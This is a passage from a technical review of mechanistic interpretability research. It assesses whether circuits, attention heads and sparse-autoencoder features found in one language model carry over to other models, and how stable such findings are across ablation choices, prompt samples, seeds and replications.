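Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what would justify extending a finding about one trained model to others and proposes five criteria for comparing mechanisms.

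| Criterion | What has to match | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The job, wherever the parts are | Both models have heads that attend to the previous token |
| Position | The layer, or the relative depth | The heads are about halfway through each model |
| Development | The time of appearance in training | The heads appear after about 2 billion tokens |
| Relation | The connections to other parts | The heads feed induction heads in a later layer |
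| Configuration | The place or shape in weight or activation space | The heads' weights lie in the same region |

Trott regards only function as strictly necessary. The other criteria can make a match more convincing, and a mismatch can be informative if it accompanies a difference in size or training data. Induction heads match well on these criteria because they have the same function and connections in many models and appear at similar relative depths and points in training.

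To try out the criteria, Trott looked for "1-back" heads, which attend to the previous token, in Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. EleutherAI had trained each size nine times from different random seeds. Trott ran sentences from ten English stories through the models at 16 checkpoints and averaged each head's attention from every token to the one before it.

The heads appeared at consistent times, usually between steps 512 and 2,000. Over training, the attention of the strongest head followed nearly the same curve in different runs of the same size, with an average correlation of 0.99. Between sizes the correlation was 0.95, and in larger models attention began to rise slightly earlier and peaked higher. High correlations are expected here, since any two curves that rise once and level off will correlate strongly. The heads' positions were less consistent, and in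 the smallest model they formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Trott measured only attention, so the study does not show that the heads have the same effect on the output.

Trott argues that researchers would still need such criteria even if programs could analyse every new model from scratch, because they would need terms for describing what the results for thousands of models have in common.

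### Testing equivalence without a description

Applying the function criterion requires working out what the parts do. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to avoid that step. They define an interpretation as an algorithmic description of a model, and an implementation as any model that fits the description. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

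Nobody can list all the implementations, so their algorithm, Congruity, samples them:

1. It changes parts outside model 1's circuit, which gives a variant that should still use the same algorithm.
2. It compares model 1's internal representations with the variant's and with model 2's, by measuring how well a linear map can convert one into the other.
3. It scores 1 if the variant is at least as close as model 2, and 0 otherwise.
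4. It does the same starting from model 2, and repeats the whole procedure n times.

If the scores add up to s, the congruity is

1 − |s/n − 1|

Two models that use the same algorithm should be about as close to each other as to their own variants. Each comparison is then about equally likely to go either way, so s is close to n and the congruity is close to 1. If n = 10 and a model's own variant is closer in 19 of the 20 comparisons, the congruity is 1 − |19/10 − 1| = 0.1.

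Adding the two directions together can hide one-sided results. If model 1's variants always win and model 2's variants always lose, s equals n and the congruity is 1, even though every comparison had a predictable result. This could happen if the changes in step 1 disturb model 2's representations much more than model 1's.

Sun and Toneva checked the method on 600 small transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. They built the transformers from six programs, four that sort the list and two that count. Models built from the same program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflects degrees of similarity.

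Sun and Toneva then applied their method to indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies, which had found different IOI circuits in the two families. The agreement isn't fully independent, though, because they used the circuits from those studies to decide which parts to change. The method doesn't require anyone to describe a circuit, but someone still has to find it, and a mistake in the circuit would affect the score.

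Sun and Toneva also prove that similar representations say something about similar algorithms. If d is the distance between two interpretations and r is the distance between the models' representations, their bounds amount to

(r − δ − Δ) / (L + 1) ≤ d ≤ r + δ + Δ + κ + 2ω

- δ is the error in linear maps between each layer's representation and the output.
- Δ is the largest difference between the two models' outputs.
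- L is how sharply the representations can change when the circuit changes.
- κ is how far apart the implementations of each interpretation can be, added over the two interpretations.
- ω is the error in recovering the relevant parts of the circuit from the representations.

The upper bound is useful only if κ is small. A vague interpretation such as "finds the right name and outputs it" fits models with very different internals, so κ is large and similar representations prove little. The lower bound is weak if δ is large, which is likely if the comparison includes early layers that do not yet contain the answer. The bounds are therefore most useful for precise descriptions of models that already behave almost identically.

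### Comparing numbers in six models

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, ran the same experiments on models from three families. The prompts were questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", and swapping the two numbers gave the corrupted version. Each of the six models answered at least 98% of the questions correctly.

In Qwen2.5-3B, patching pointed to two heads in layer 24 that both receive information from a head in layer 20. One contributes most to a neuron that promotes "Yes", and the other to a neuron that promotes "No". Qwen3-1.7B has a similar branching structure, while the other two Qwen models each have a single leading head.

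For each model, the table shows the share of the logit difference restored by patching its two strongest heads. The last column shows whether "Yes" and "No" prompts formed separate groups before the strongest head's layer. Bhardia and colleagues judged this from plots of the activations along the two directions in which they varied most.

| Model | Strongest head's layer | Strongest head | Next head | Already separate |
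|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17 of 28 | 0.32 | 0.28 | No |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24 of 36 | 0.37 | 0.20 | No |
| Qwen3-4B | 22 of 36 | 0.33 | 0.17 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18 of 28 | 0.22 | 0.13 | No |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-following | 15 of 32 | 0.23 | 0.09 | Yes |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-following | 25 of 42 | 0.08 | 0.07 | Yes |

Bhardia and colleagues conclude that a few heads compute the answer in the Qwen models, while in Llama and Gemma the work is spread over many components and starts earlier. The strongest heads in the Qwen models are all 61% to 67% of the way through the layers, so they match in relative position as well as function.

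The contrast with the other families is less certain. Llama's strongest head stands out from its second strongest more clearly than Qwen2.5-7B's does, so the head scores do not show that Llama's computation is more spread out. The last column is better evidence, but a plot of two directions can miss a signal that lies along a third. A probe trained on the activations before the strongest head's layer would be a better test. The Llama and Gemma models are also the largest of the six and the only instruction-following ones, so size or later training, rather than family, could explain the difference.

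### Similar attention patterns with different effects

In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) tested whether heads with the same attention pattern have the same effect in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE, the three models in the checkpoint comparison above. Xu selected heads by what they attend to, replaced their outputs with an average, and measured the change in accuracy. As a control, Xu removed equal numbers of random heads from the same layers, with ten random draws for each comparison. The table gives the changes on IOI in percentage points.

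| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| *Accuracy before removal* | *90%* | *88%* | *59%* |

Previous-token heads are essential in Pythia, but removing them slightly improves OLMo's accuracy. A catalogue that reused the Pythia entry for OLMo would therefore list the wrong heads as most important.

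Part of the disagreement comes from using accuracy as the measure. All three models gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on more than 99% of prompts, but OLMoE's accuracy is low because it often ranks a word that isn't a name first. Removing OLMoE's S-inhibition heads left its accuracy almost unchanged but cut the logit difference between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95, so S-inhibition heads seem to matter in all three models.

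The name movers in Pythia are another doubtful case. Xu concludes that they merely reflect an answer computed earlier, because removing them did no harm. But removing GPT-2 small's name movers also seems to do little harm, because other heads take over. In Pythia, removing the name movers and the S-inhibition heads together reduced accuracy to 38%, about 20 points lower than removing the S-inhibition heads alone, and the model then preferred the wrong name on average. Pythia's name movers therefore seem to contribute at least when other heads are missing.

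Xu's prompts may also differ from the usual ones in some important way. GPT-2 small preferred the right name on only 57% of them, compared with 99.3% in Wang and colleagues' original study.

The other three tasks gave similarly mixed results. On Greater-Than, which all three models solve almost perfectly, removing five heads that attend to the starting year lowered Pythia's score by 69 points, OLMoE's by 5 and OLMo's by 1. Removing random heads had almost no effect. In variable binding, the model is given the cities where two people live and must complete a sentence such as "Anna lives in". Five heads in Pythia seemed to look up the right city, but removing them raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of the five were mainly attention sinks, and Xu suggests that they had been interfering with the answer.

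Xu stresses that no two of the twelve task-model combinations share both the same most important group of heads and the same effect size. That standard is very strict, since two effects are rarely the same size. On variable binding, removing previous-token heads did the most damage in both OLMo (32 points) and OLMoE (38 points). These heads were also the most important group in OLMoE on Greater-Than and on continuing sequences such as days of the week. Xu proposes that mixture-of-experts models generally build on previous-token heads, but the study includes only one such model, from a single training run.

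### Shared neurons and features

Before researchers compared families, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) tested a much easier case, comparing five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seeds. For every neuron in one model, the researchers found the neuron in each other model whose activity correlated most strongly with it over 100 million tokens, then subtracted the correlation expected from random mixtures of neurons. After this subtraction, the correlation was above 0.5 for 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1%) and for about 4% of the neurons in GPT-2 small.

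These universal neurons usually had clear meanings, such as responding when the previous token contains a comma. But most neurons had no close match even under these favourable conditions, so neuron labels from one model can't simply be copied to another.

Features seem to transfer better, although separately trained dictionaries have to be matched afterwards. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) paired each feature in one model with the feature in another that was active on the most similar tokens, then tested whether the paired features were arranged in similar ways. The similarity score between a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs.

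That score covers only a selected part of each dictionary. Lan and colleagues discarded pairs that responded to punctuation or had no top token in common, and they allowed each partner to match only one feature. This typically left about 20% of the pairs. The main comparisons were also limited to models in the same family that split text into tokens in the same way.

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson et al., 2026) trained a single dictionary for four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families, so features did not have to be matched between models afterwards. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but the feature numbers are shared. For half of the training, the active features are selected using all four models together. For the other half, they are selected using one model and applied to all four. The shared dictionary explained 96.6%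 as much of the variation in activations as separate dictionaries did. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) also used one dictionary for several models, and found a Jaccard index of about 0.6 between the sets of features active in different models on the same text.

Some of this agreement is built in, because Ognev and colleagues trained the models to use the same features. They did not train for shared labels, so the label results are more informative. A label that described a feature's activity well in one model usually did so in the others, with correlations of about 0.92 between models. Scores for the feature's effect on the output had a correlation of only 0.37, so different models can evidently use the same feature for different computations.

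*Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, a 2026 workshop paper by Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues, found the same pattern in the circuits of image models, using cross-layer transcoders extended to cover two models at once. For each pair, a few hundred features that appeared in both models' circuits for a class, such as "rabbit", were enough for 89% to 98% of the full circuits' accuracy. The two models shared hundreds of other features that were important in only one of the circuits. The researchers also transferred a class from one model to another without further training, which is stronger evidence than overlap alone. Shared dictionaries can also reveal differences between models, as in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026).

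### Carrying a circuit to a larger model

If small and large models share mechanisms, a circuit from the small one might help to find the circuit in the large one. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried this with Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models. Their method, DFA, starts with a list s of importance scores for the small model's heads and MLP blocks, and multiplies it by a learned matrix W:

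predicted scores = s × W

The 1-billion-parameter Llama model has 528 components and the 3-billion one has 700, so the matrix W has about 370,000 entries. To learn them, DFA turns each predicted score into a mask on a component, like the masks in edge pruning. It then adjusts W to keep the large model's output close to normal while keeping as few components as possible. This training requires many runs of the large model, so DFA saves work only if the same W is used for many tasks.

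Shao and colleagues used six tasks from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, including indirect object identification (IOI), arithmetic and science questions. In the hardest test, they learned W from five tasks and predicted the circuit for the sixth. Between the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models, the average circuit performance ratio (CPR, where higher is better) was 0.44. Scoring the larger model directly gave 0.38, and a random W gave 0.25.

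The next table gives the CPR for multiple-choice questions, using the best version of DFA for each pair of models.

| Small → large model | DFA | Direct scoring | DFA as a share of direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B → 3B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% |
| Llama-3, 1B → 8B | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% |
| Llama-3, 3B → 8B | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B → 3B | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% |
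| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B → 3B | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% |

Shao and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between models of similar size. But DFA's own score was about the same for the 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Its score as a percentage of direct scoring's fell because direct scoring worked twice as well on the larger model. On subtraction in the 3-billion-parameter model, direct scoring got 0.25, no better than random, so DFA's higher score there means little. In the Qwen models, DFA was only slightly better than random, even between models of similar size.

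If DFA depends on the small model's scores, shuffling them should ruin the prediction. On four tasks it did, reducing the CPR to between 0.25 and 0.28. But on the easier science questions, the shuffled scores gave a CPR of 0.40, compared with 0.47 for the real ones. On that task, W seems to have learned mainly which components of the large model are important in general. Shao and colleagues did not try to transfer circuits from one family to another.

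### Why the results disagree

Studies that find sharing mostly compare features, while those that find differences mostly compare attention heads and their effects. These findings are compatible because two models can both represent "this name has already occurred" but use different heads to act on it. The results for the shared dictionary fit this explanation, since labels transferred much better than effects on the output.

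Whether models share a mechanism also depends on the standard for "the same". Gurnee and colleagues distinguish models that give the same outputs, use the same algorithm, represent the same information or contain the same specialised parts. The six models that compared numbers give the same outputs but may not meet the other standards. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for modular arithmetic in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models were 52% to 82% similar in structure, which readers could take as evidence for or against a common mechanism. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a comparison of code models, found that the same programming languages shared the most circuitry in each model, but that the amount they shared differed between models.

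The choice of task can also make models look more or less alike. Attending to the previous token is simple and useful for almost any text, so it is likely to appear in every model. IOI requires several steps, which a model can divide among its heads in many ways. The wording of a task can matter too. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits within the same model for 136 pairs of task variants and found that a circuit for one variant often failed on the other. Teams that study different models with different prompts may therefore mistake a difference between prompts for a difference between models.

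### When an entry can be reused

An existing entry is best treated as a hypothesis about models in other families. Suppose the catalogue lists S-inhibition heads in Pythia 1B that suppress the repeated name. An auditor could select the heads in the new model that attend to that name, remove them, and compare the damage with that from removing random heads in the same layers. Measuring both accuracy and logit difference would avoid the problem with OLMoE. If removing the selected heads does no more damage than removing random ones, the auditor should check for backup heads before rejecting the hypothesis.

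The hypothesis is more likely to hold for a model of the same family and similar size, or for a basic operation such as attending to the previous token. Even then, researchers can't take the new model's head numbers or effect size from the entry. For a model from a different family, or a change from a dense model to a mixture of experts, Xu recommends finding the circuit again and testing every candidate type of head. The same caution is reasonable for a new set of prompts.

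Feature labels are easier to reuse if a new model can be attached to an existing dictionary. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) does this with a linear map from the new model to one whose features already have labels. Ognev and colleagues instead train a new encoder and decoder and leave the shared dictionary unchanged. When they attached Gemma-3 to a dictionary trained on three other models, their method explained 98% as much variation as Gemma's own dictionary, compared with 69% for a linear map. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) adds a separate record of what the existing features cannot express, so an auditor can see what the labels leave out. With all three methods, the auditor would still have to test what a feature does in the new model.

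Finding the circuit again is usually quick compared with writing the prompt pairs and checking the explanation. An entry would therefore save the most work if it included its prompts, scoring rule and interventions in a form others could run on a new model.

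## Whether repeated analyses agree

If a catalogue entry includes its prompts and interventions, others can repeat the analysis on the same model. They might use a fresh sample of prompts, a different random seed, or another equally reasonable setting. If the result changes, the entry partly reflects those choices rather than the model.

Researchers usually measure the agreement between two circuits with the Jaccard index. Two 100-edge circuits that share 60 edges contain 140 distinct edges in total, so they score 60/140, or 0.43. They would need to share 89 to score 0.8. The score expected by chance depends on the circuits' size. Two random 100-edge circuits in GPT-2 small, which has about 32,000 edges, would usually share none, while two random selections of 70% of a model's components would score about 0.54.

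### The choice of ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that go into an ablation test:

- how finely to divide the model,
- whether to ablate whole components or single edges,
- what value to put in,
- which token positions to change,
- whether to remove information from a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one,
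- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

The seven earlier studies they examined had used seven different combinations.

Miller and colleagues then retested the published indirect object identification (IOI) circuit under other combinations of ablation choices. The original test replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages and gave a faithfulness score of 87%. When they ablated edges instead of heads, the median score rose well above 100%. Some other combinations gave scores below zero, which means the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one.

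Even the order of averaging and dividing affected the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so averaging first gives a recovery of 100% of the behaviour. Calculating the recovery for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The original study averaged the logit differences first, which gave the lower score.

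Which circuit is correct can also depend on the type of ablation. In the compiled Tracr model that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, one edge carries only token positions to the attention head. Positions are the same in the clean and corrupted prompts, so swapping in the corrupted activation changes nothing, while setting the activation to zero breaks the model. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under swapping. Conmy and colleagues tested three discovery methods that rely on swapping, or an approximation of it, but graded them against the zero-ablation circuit. When Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges and graded all three against the swapping circuit, all three got perfect scores.

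Seth and colleagues cite Miller and colleagues for their claim that switching the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. Miller and colleagues mainly showed that a fixed circuit's scores change with the ablation, but Seth and colleagues' own results with CircuitKIT do contain reversals. They ran six algorithms on IOI in GPT-2 small. For the patching score, they gave every edge outside the circuit its value from the corrupted prompt, and for the ablation score, they set every component outside the circuit to zero. The last column counts how many of 15 heads from the published circuit were among each algorithm's 15 top-scoring components.

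| Algorithm | Patching score | Zero-ablation score | Published heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 |

EAP-GP, a variant of EAP-IG that adapts its path between the two prompts, ties for first place under patching but comes fifth under zero ablation. CD-T rises from fourth under patching to first under zero ablation. ACDC's low scores may be misleading, because every method in the comparison had to keep a fixed number of components, and ACDC normally determines the circuit size itself.

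The same disagreement appeared on a safety task. Seth and colleagues looked for the circuit that makes Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct answer "No" to harmful requests and "Yes" to harmless ones. Under patching, the circuit kept 85% of the difference between the two kinds of request. Under zero ablation, "Yes" became the more likely answer to harmful requests. An auditor who saw only the patching score could wrongly conclude that the circuit was enough for the model to refuse.

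Later researchers have mostly responded by testing under more than one ablation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares discovery methods under each of several ablations, including one that replaces a part with the constant that least harms the model's predictions. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses zero ablation and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation. In Gupta and colleagues' InterpBench models, the parts outside the circuit that mattered under zero ablation had little or no effect when their activations were averaged or swapped instead.

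Testing under several ablations can also expose a false finding. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* looked for separate circuits for copying common and rare words. Edges found only for words of one frequency seemed to help slightly more with those words than with others. This advantage was statistically significant when the ablation used corrupted prompts, but not when it used averages. With zeros, the advantage almost vanished, and it changed sign in two of the five models. The paper therefore attributes the advantage to the ablation rather than the model.

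Sometimes the right ablation depends on the question. Miller and colleagues recommend replacing activations with zeros if the IOI circuit should include whatever makes the model predict a name, and with averages if it should only explain which name the model predicts. If an entry states the ablation but not the question, readers cannot judge whether the choice was sensible.

### Resampled prompts and changed settings

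Even with a fixed ablation, the choice of prompts affects the result. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) calculated the exact effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half its average size. For EAP's estimates, the standard deviation was larger than the average. A score averaged over a modest number of prompts can therefore be quite uncertain, and a small change in it can move an edge across the threshold for inclusion.

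Méloux and colleagues then ran EAP-IG repeatedly on IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They changed the prompts in three ways, including bootstrap resampling, which draws a new set of the same size from the original prompts and allows repeats. The table gives averages over models and tasks.

| Change to the prompts | Mean Jaccard index | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
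|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling, 100 times | 0.56 | 44% |
| New prompts from the same source | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Surprisingly, reusing the original prompts gave less stable circuits than writing new prompts. This may be partly because a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts, so it acts like a smaller dataset. The paraphrase results also leave out subject-verb agreement, whose prompts were too simple to reword. The last column shows that many of these circuits imitated the model badly, and their instability doesn't show that good circuits would be equally unstable.

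Changes in the settings could have even larger effects. For IOI in the instruction-following Llama model, the circuits from two gradient methods had a Jaccard index of 0.07. These circuits were small, with six and nine edges, and shared one edge. For Greater-Than, two versions of EAP-IG with different settings scored 0.09, with circuits of 10 and 28 edges. Even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one, the index would have been only 0.36. A catalogue should therefore give the sizes of the circuits alongside the index.

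Methods that don't use gradients can also give unstable results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* ran ACDC three times for each kind of word, sampling new prompts each time. The mean Jaccard index between runs was 0.80 in Pythia-70M and 0.39 in Pythia-1.4B, although the different circuits worked about equally well. Keeping only the edges that most runs selected raised accuracy by about five percentage points, so repeated runs can improve a catalogue entry as well as test it.

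Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 bootstrap resamples and tentatively suggest a mean Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. The circuits in their own study average well below that. A single cut-off would favour large circuits, which overlap more by chance, so comparing each circuit with random circuits of the same size would be fairer.

### CircuitKIT's six checks

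CircuitKIT, released in July 2026, makes these comparisons easier because its thirteen algorithms share one file format. Seth and colleagues provide six checks that can run on any such file:

- patching everything outside the circuit,
- ablating everything outside the circuit,
- repeating the search on other samples of the data,
- rewording the prompts or corrupting them differently,
- comparing the circuit with others of the same size, chosen at random or by the size of their weights,
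- applying the circuit to a related task.

They ran four of these checks on circuits that EAP-IG found in models from six families. The table leaves out the comparison with random circuits. Its Jaccard indices are averages over three samples of the data.

| Model | IOI: patching | IOI: zero ablation | IOI: Jaccard | Greater-Than: patching | Greater-Than: zero ablation | Greater-Than: Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
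| GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Phi-2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

All twelve circuits look excellent when tested with patching, but their results differ under zero ablation. In Gemma-2-2B, the IOI circuit has a perfect patching score but keeps only 24% of the behaviour under zero ablation. It is also only 1.2 times as good as a random circuit of the same size.

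The high Jaccard indices partly reflect the size of the circuits. At the setting Seth and colleagues used, a circuit keeps about 70% of a model's heads and MLP blocks, so random circuits would score 0.54. If two circuits of this size have an index of 0.80, about 89% of each circuit's components are also in the other, compared with 70% by chance. This agreement is real, but the circuits are too large for most readers to use as explanations. Méloux and colleagues' much lower scores don't contradict this result, because they came from comparing small sets of edges.

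Three samples are too few to show how often a search goes wrong, as Seth and colleagues acknowledge. The main benefit of the shared format is that others can run more samples without rewriting the analysis.

### Feature dictionaries trained twice

A catalogue of learned features has an extra source of variation, because training a dictionary starts from random weights. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its SAEs were robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement between seeds with larger dictionaries and TopK, a newer design that keeps a fixed number of features active on each token.

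Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with about 32,000 features each on one MLP block of Pythia-160M. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their starting weights differed. A standard matching algorithm then paired the features one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared the directions it reads or the directions it writes, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

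In this comparison, 42% of the features met this standard. In dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, 30% did. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia block, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Smaller dictionaries, longer training and the older ReLU design increased the overlap.

Many of the unshared features had sensible labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 in a detection test. The feature matched to it in the other SAE responded to something unrelated. A researcher who searched only that other SAE for the concept might wrongly conclude that the model does not represent it. Paulo and Belrose therefore regard an SAE as a useful way of dividing up a model's activations, not as a complete list of the features it uses.

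Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a more optimistic interpretation in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature of one dictionary reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The average may be higher partly because the dictionaries were smaller, with about 16,000 features.

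The unstable features also mattered less. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to the rebuilt activations and the model's predictions.

Their explanation is that different runs divide the same region of activation space in different ways. Suppose a model represents compass directions on a flat plane. One dictionary might have features for north, east, south and west, while another has features for north-east, south-east, south-west and north-west. No feature in one dictionary would closely match a feature in the other, but both dictionaries would describe the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features from different runs cover similar regions. But these regions have an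 effective dimension about 60% of that of the whole space, so sharing a region is much weaker agreement than sharing a feature.

As a practical remedy, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and used the features that reappeared most often to initialize a new dictionary. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. A catalogue could also publish each feature's reappearance rate, but this would require training several dictionaries instead of one.

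### Random networks as a control

Repeated runs can agree on something that has little to do with what a model learned. Heap and colleagues (2025), cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and still obtained plausible automatic labels. Even an untrained transformer gives each token its own vector, so a feature can respond to, say, the percent sign. The label "percent signs" is then accurate but doesn't describe anything the model learned.

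Cataloguers can control for this by running the same labelling program on a randomly initialised copy of the model. If the labels score equally well on both, the score is no evidence of learning.

One possible reply is that trained models have more abstract features than random networks. Gerasimov and colleagues provide some indirect support for this. In the trained GPT-2, the word "phrase" appeared in 32% of the descriptions of stable features and 4% of those of unstable features, while "substring" appeared in 11% and 39%, respectively. A random network could easily produce features for substrings, but features for grammatical roles would be harder to explain without training. Running the same comparison on a random network would test this directly.

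Causal tests give stronger evidence that features reflect what a model has learned. Removing the stable features made GPT-2 worse at predicting text, which a random network cannot do in the first place. The random-network control therefore matters most for feature labels that have no causal test, which include most labels in public catalogues.

### Replications of circuit tracing

Several organisations have rebuilt the attribution-graph method with their own code. Besides circuit-tracer, there is EleutherAI's Attribute library and a version that Goodfire made for its own research. Lindsey and colleagues report that these versions reproduced many of the original findings. The graphs generally made sense and showed both expected and unexpected mechanisms, but they had gaps and parts that nobody could interpret.

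This is good evidence that the method does not depend on one team's software. It is weaker evidence for the mechanisms Anthropic described in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because that model's weights are not public. The replications used smaller models, and Lindsey and colleagues say the behaviours in them were often less "exciting". Members of the original team also helped write the review, so the assessment is not fully independent.

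Groups' results can also differ because of the transcoders they use. In one GPT-2 experiment, extra training brought the transcoder version's output closer to the real model's, reducing the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20. But it slightly lowered the replacement score, which measures how much of the computation the features capture, from 0.723 to 0.705. Groups that optimise for different measures would therefore choose different transcoders, and could get different graphs from the same prompt.

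Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* checks circuit tracing against an earlier explanation of the Greater-Than task. Researchers had found neurons in GPT-2 small that raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower those of years before it. Goodfire trained cross-layer transcoders with 589,824 features in total, made a graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and selected the features that most influenced the likely answers. It then varied the starting year to see how those features responded.

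Part of the mechanism reappeared. Several influential features, mostly in later layers, raised the scores of larger numbers. They also tended to fire on ordinary text just before a larger number in a sequence.

The features depended much less on the starting year than the neurons did. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" favoured years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 as the end of a war that began in 90. Another feature contributed only when the starting year was 11. Some features had no counterpart in the earlier explanation, including one that favoured even numbers after odd ones. Another favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

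Goodfire suggests that its results may differ because it chose all the features from one prompt, which would favour features specific to the year 1711. The earlier researchers had combined results from many prompts. Another possible reason is that Goodfire measured each feature's effect on the output separately, which ignores interactions between features. The study therefore does not show whether the transcoders lost the mechanism or the feature selection missed it. Choosing features from graphs for many starting years would help settle this.

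### False positives in a large catalogue

Testing 100 behaviours in each of 50 models takes 5,000 tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive and none of the proposed mechanisms is real, the catalogue will gain about 250 false entries. The 5% is an illustration, because discovery methods rarely come with a known false-positive rate. Some methods always return the highest-scoring edges, so they will produce a circuit even for a behaviour the model does not have.

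If some of the proposed mechanisms were real, there would be fewer false entries, but they could still be common. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 proposed mechanisms are real and the test detects 80% of them. The catalogue would gain 800 correct entries. Testing the other 4,000 at the 5% level would add 200 false ones, so one entry in five would be wrong.

Trying several settings makes a false positive more likely. With five discovery methods and three ablations, a researcher has 15 chances to get a passing result. If each attempt had a 5% chance of passing by luck and the attempts were independent, at least one would pass 54% of the time. Real attempts would be correlated, so the figure would be lower, but still well above 5%. Researchers therefore need to fix the catalogue's settings before looking at the results, or count every attempt as a test.

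The usual correction is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false entries among those that pass. It uses p-values, where a p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if there is no real mechanism. For a 5% limit on 5,000 tests, a program

1. sorts the p-values from smallest to largest,
2. compares the k-th with 0.05 × k / 5,000,
3. finds the largest k for which the p-value is no greater than this limit,
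4. accepts that result and all those before it.

If 800 results pass, the largest p-value among them can be at most 0.008.

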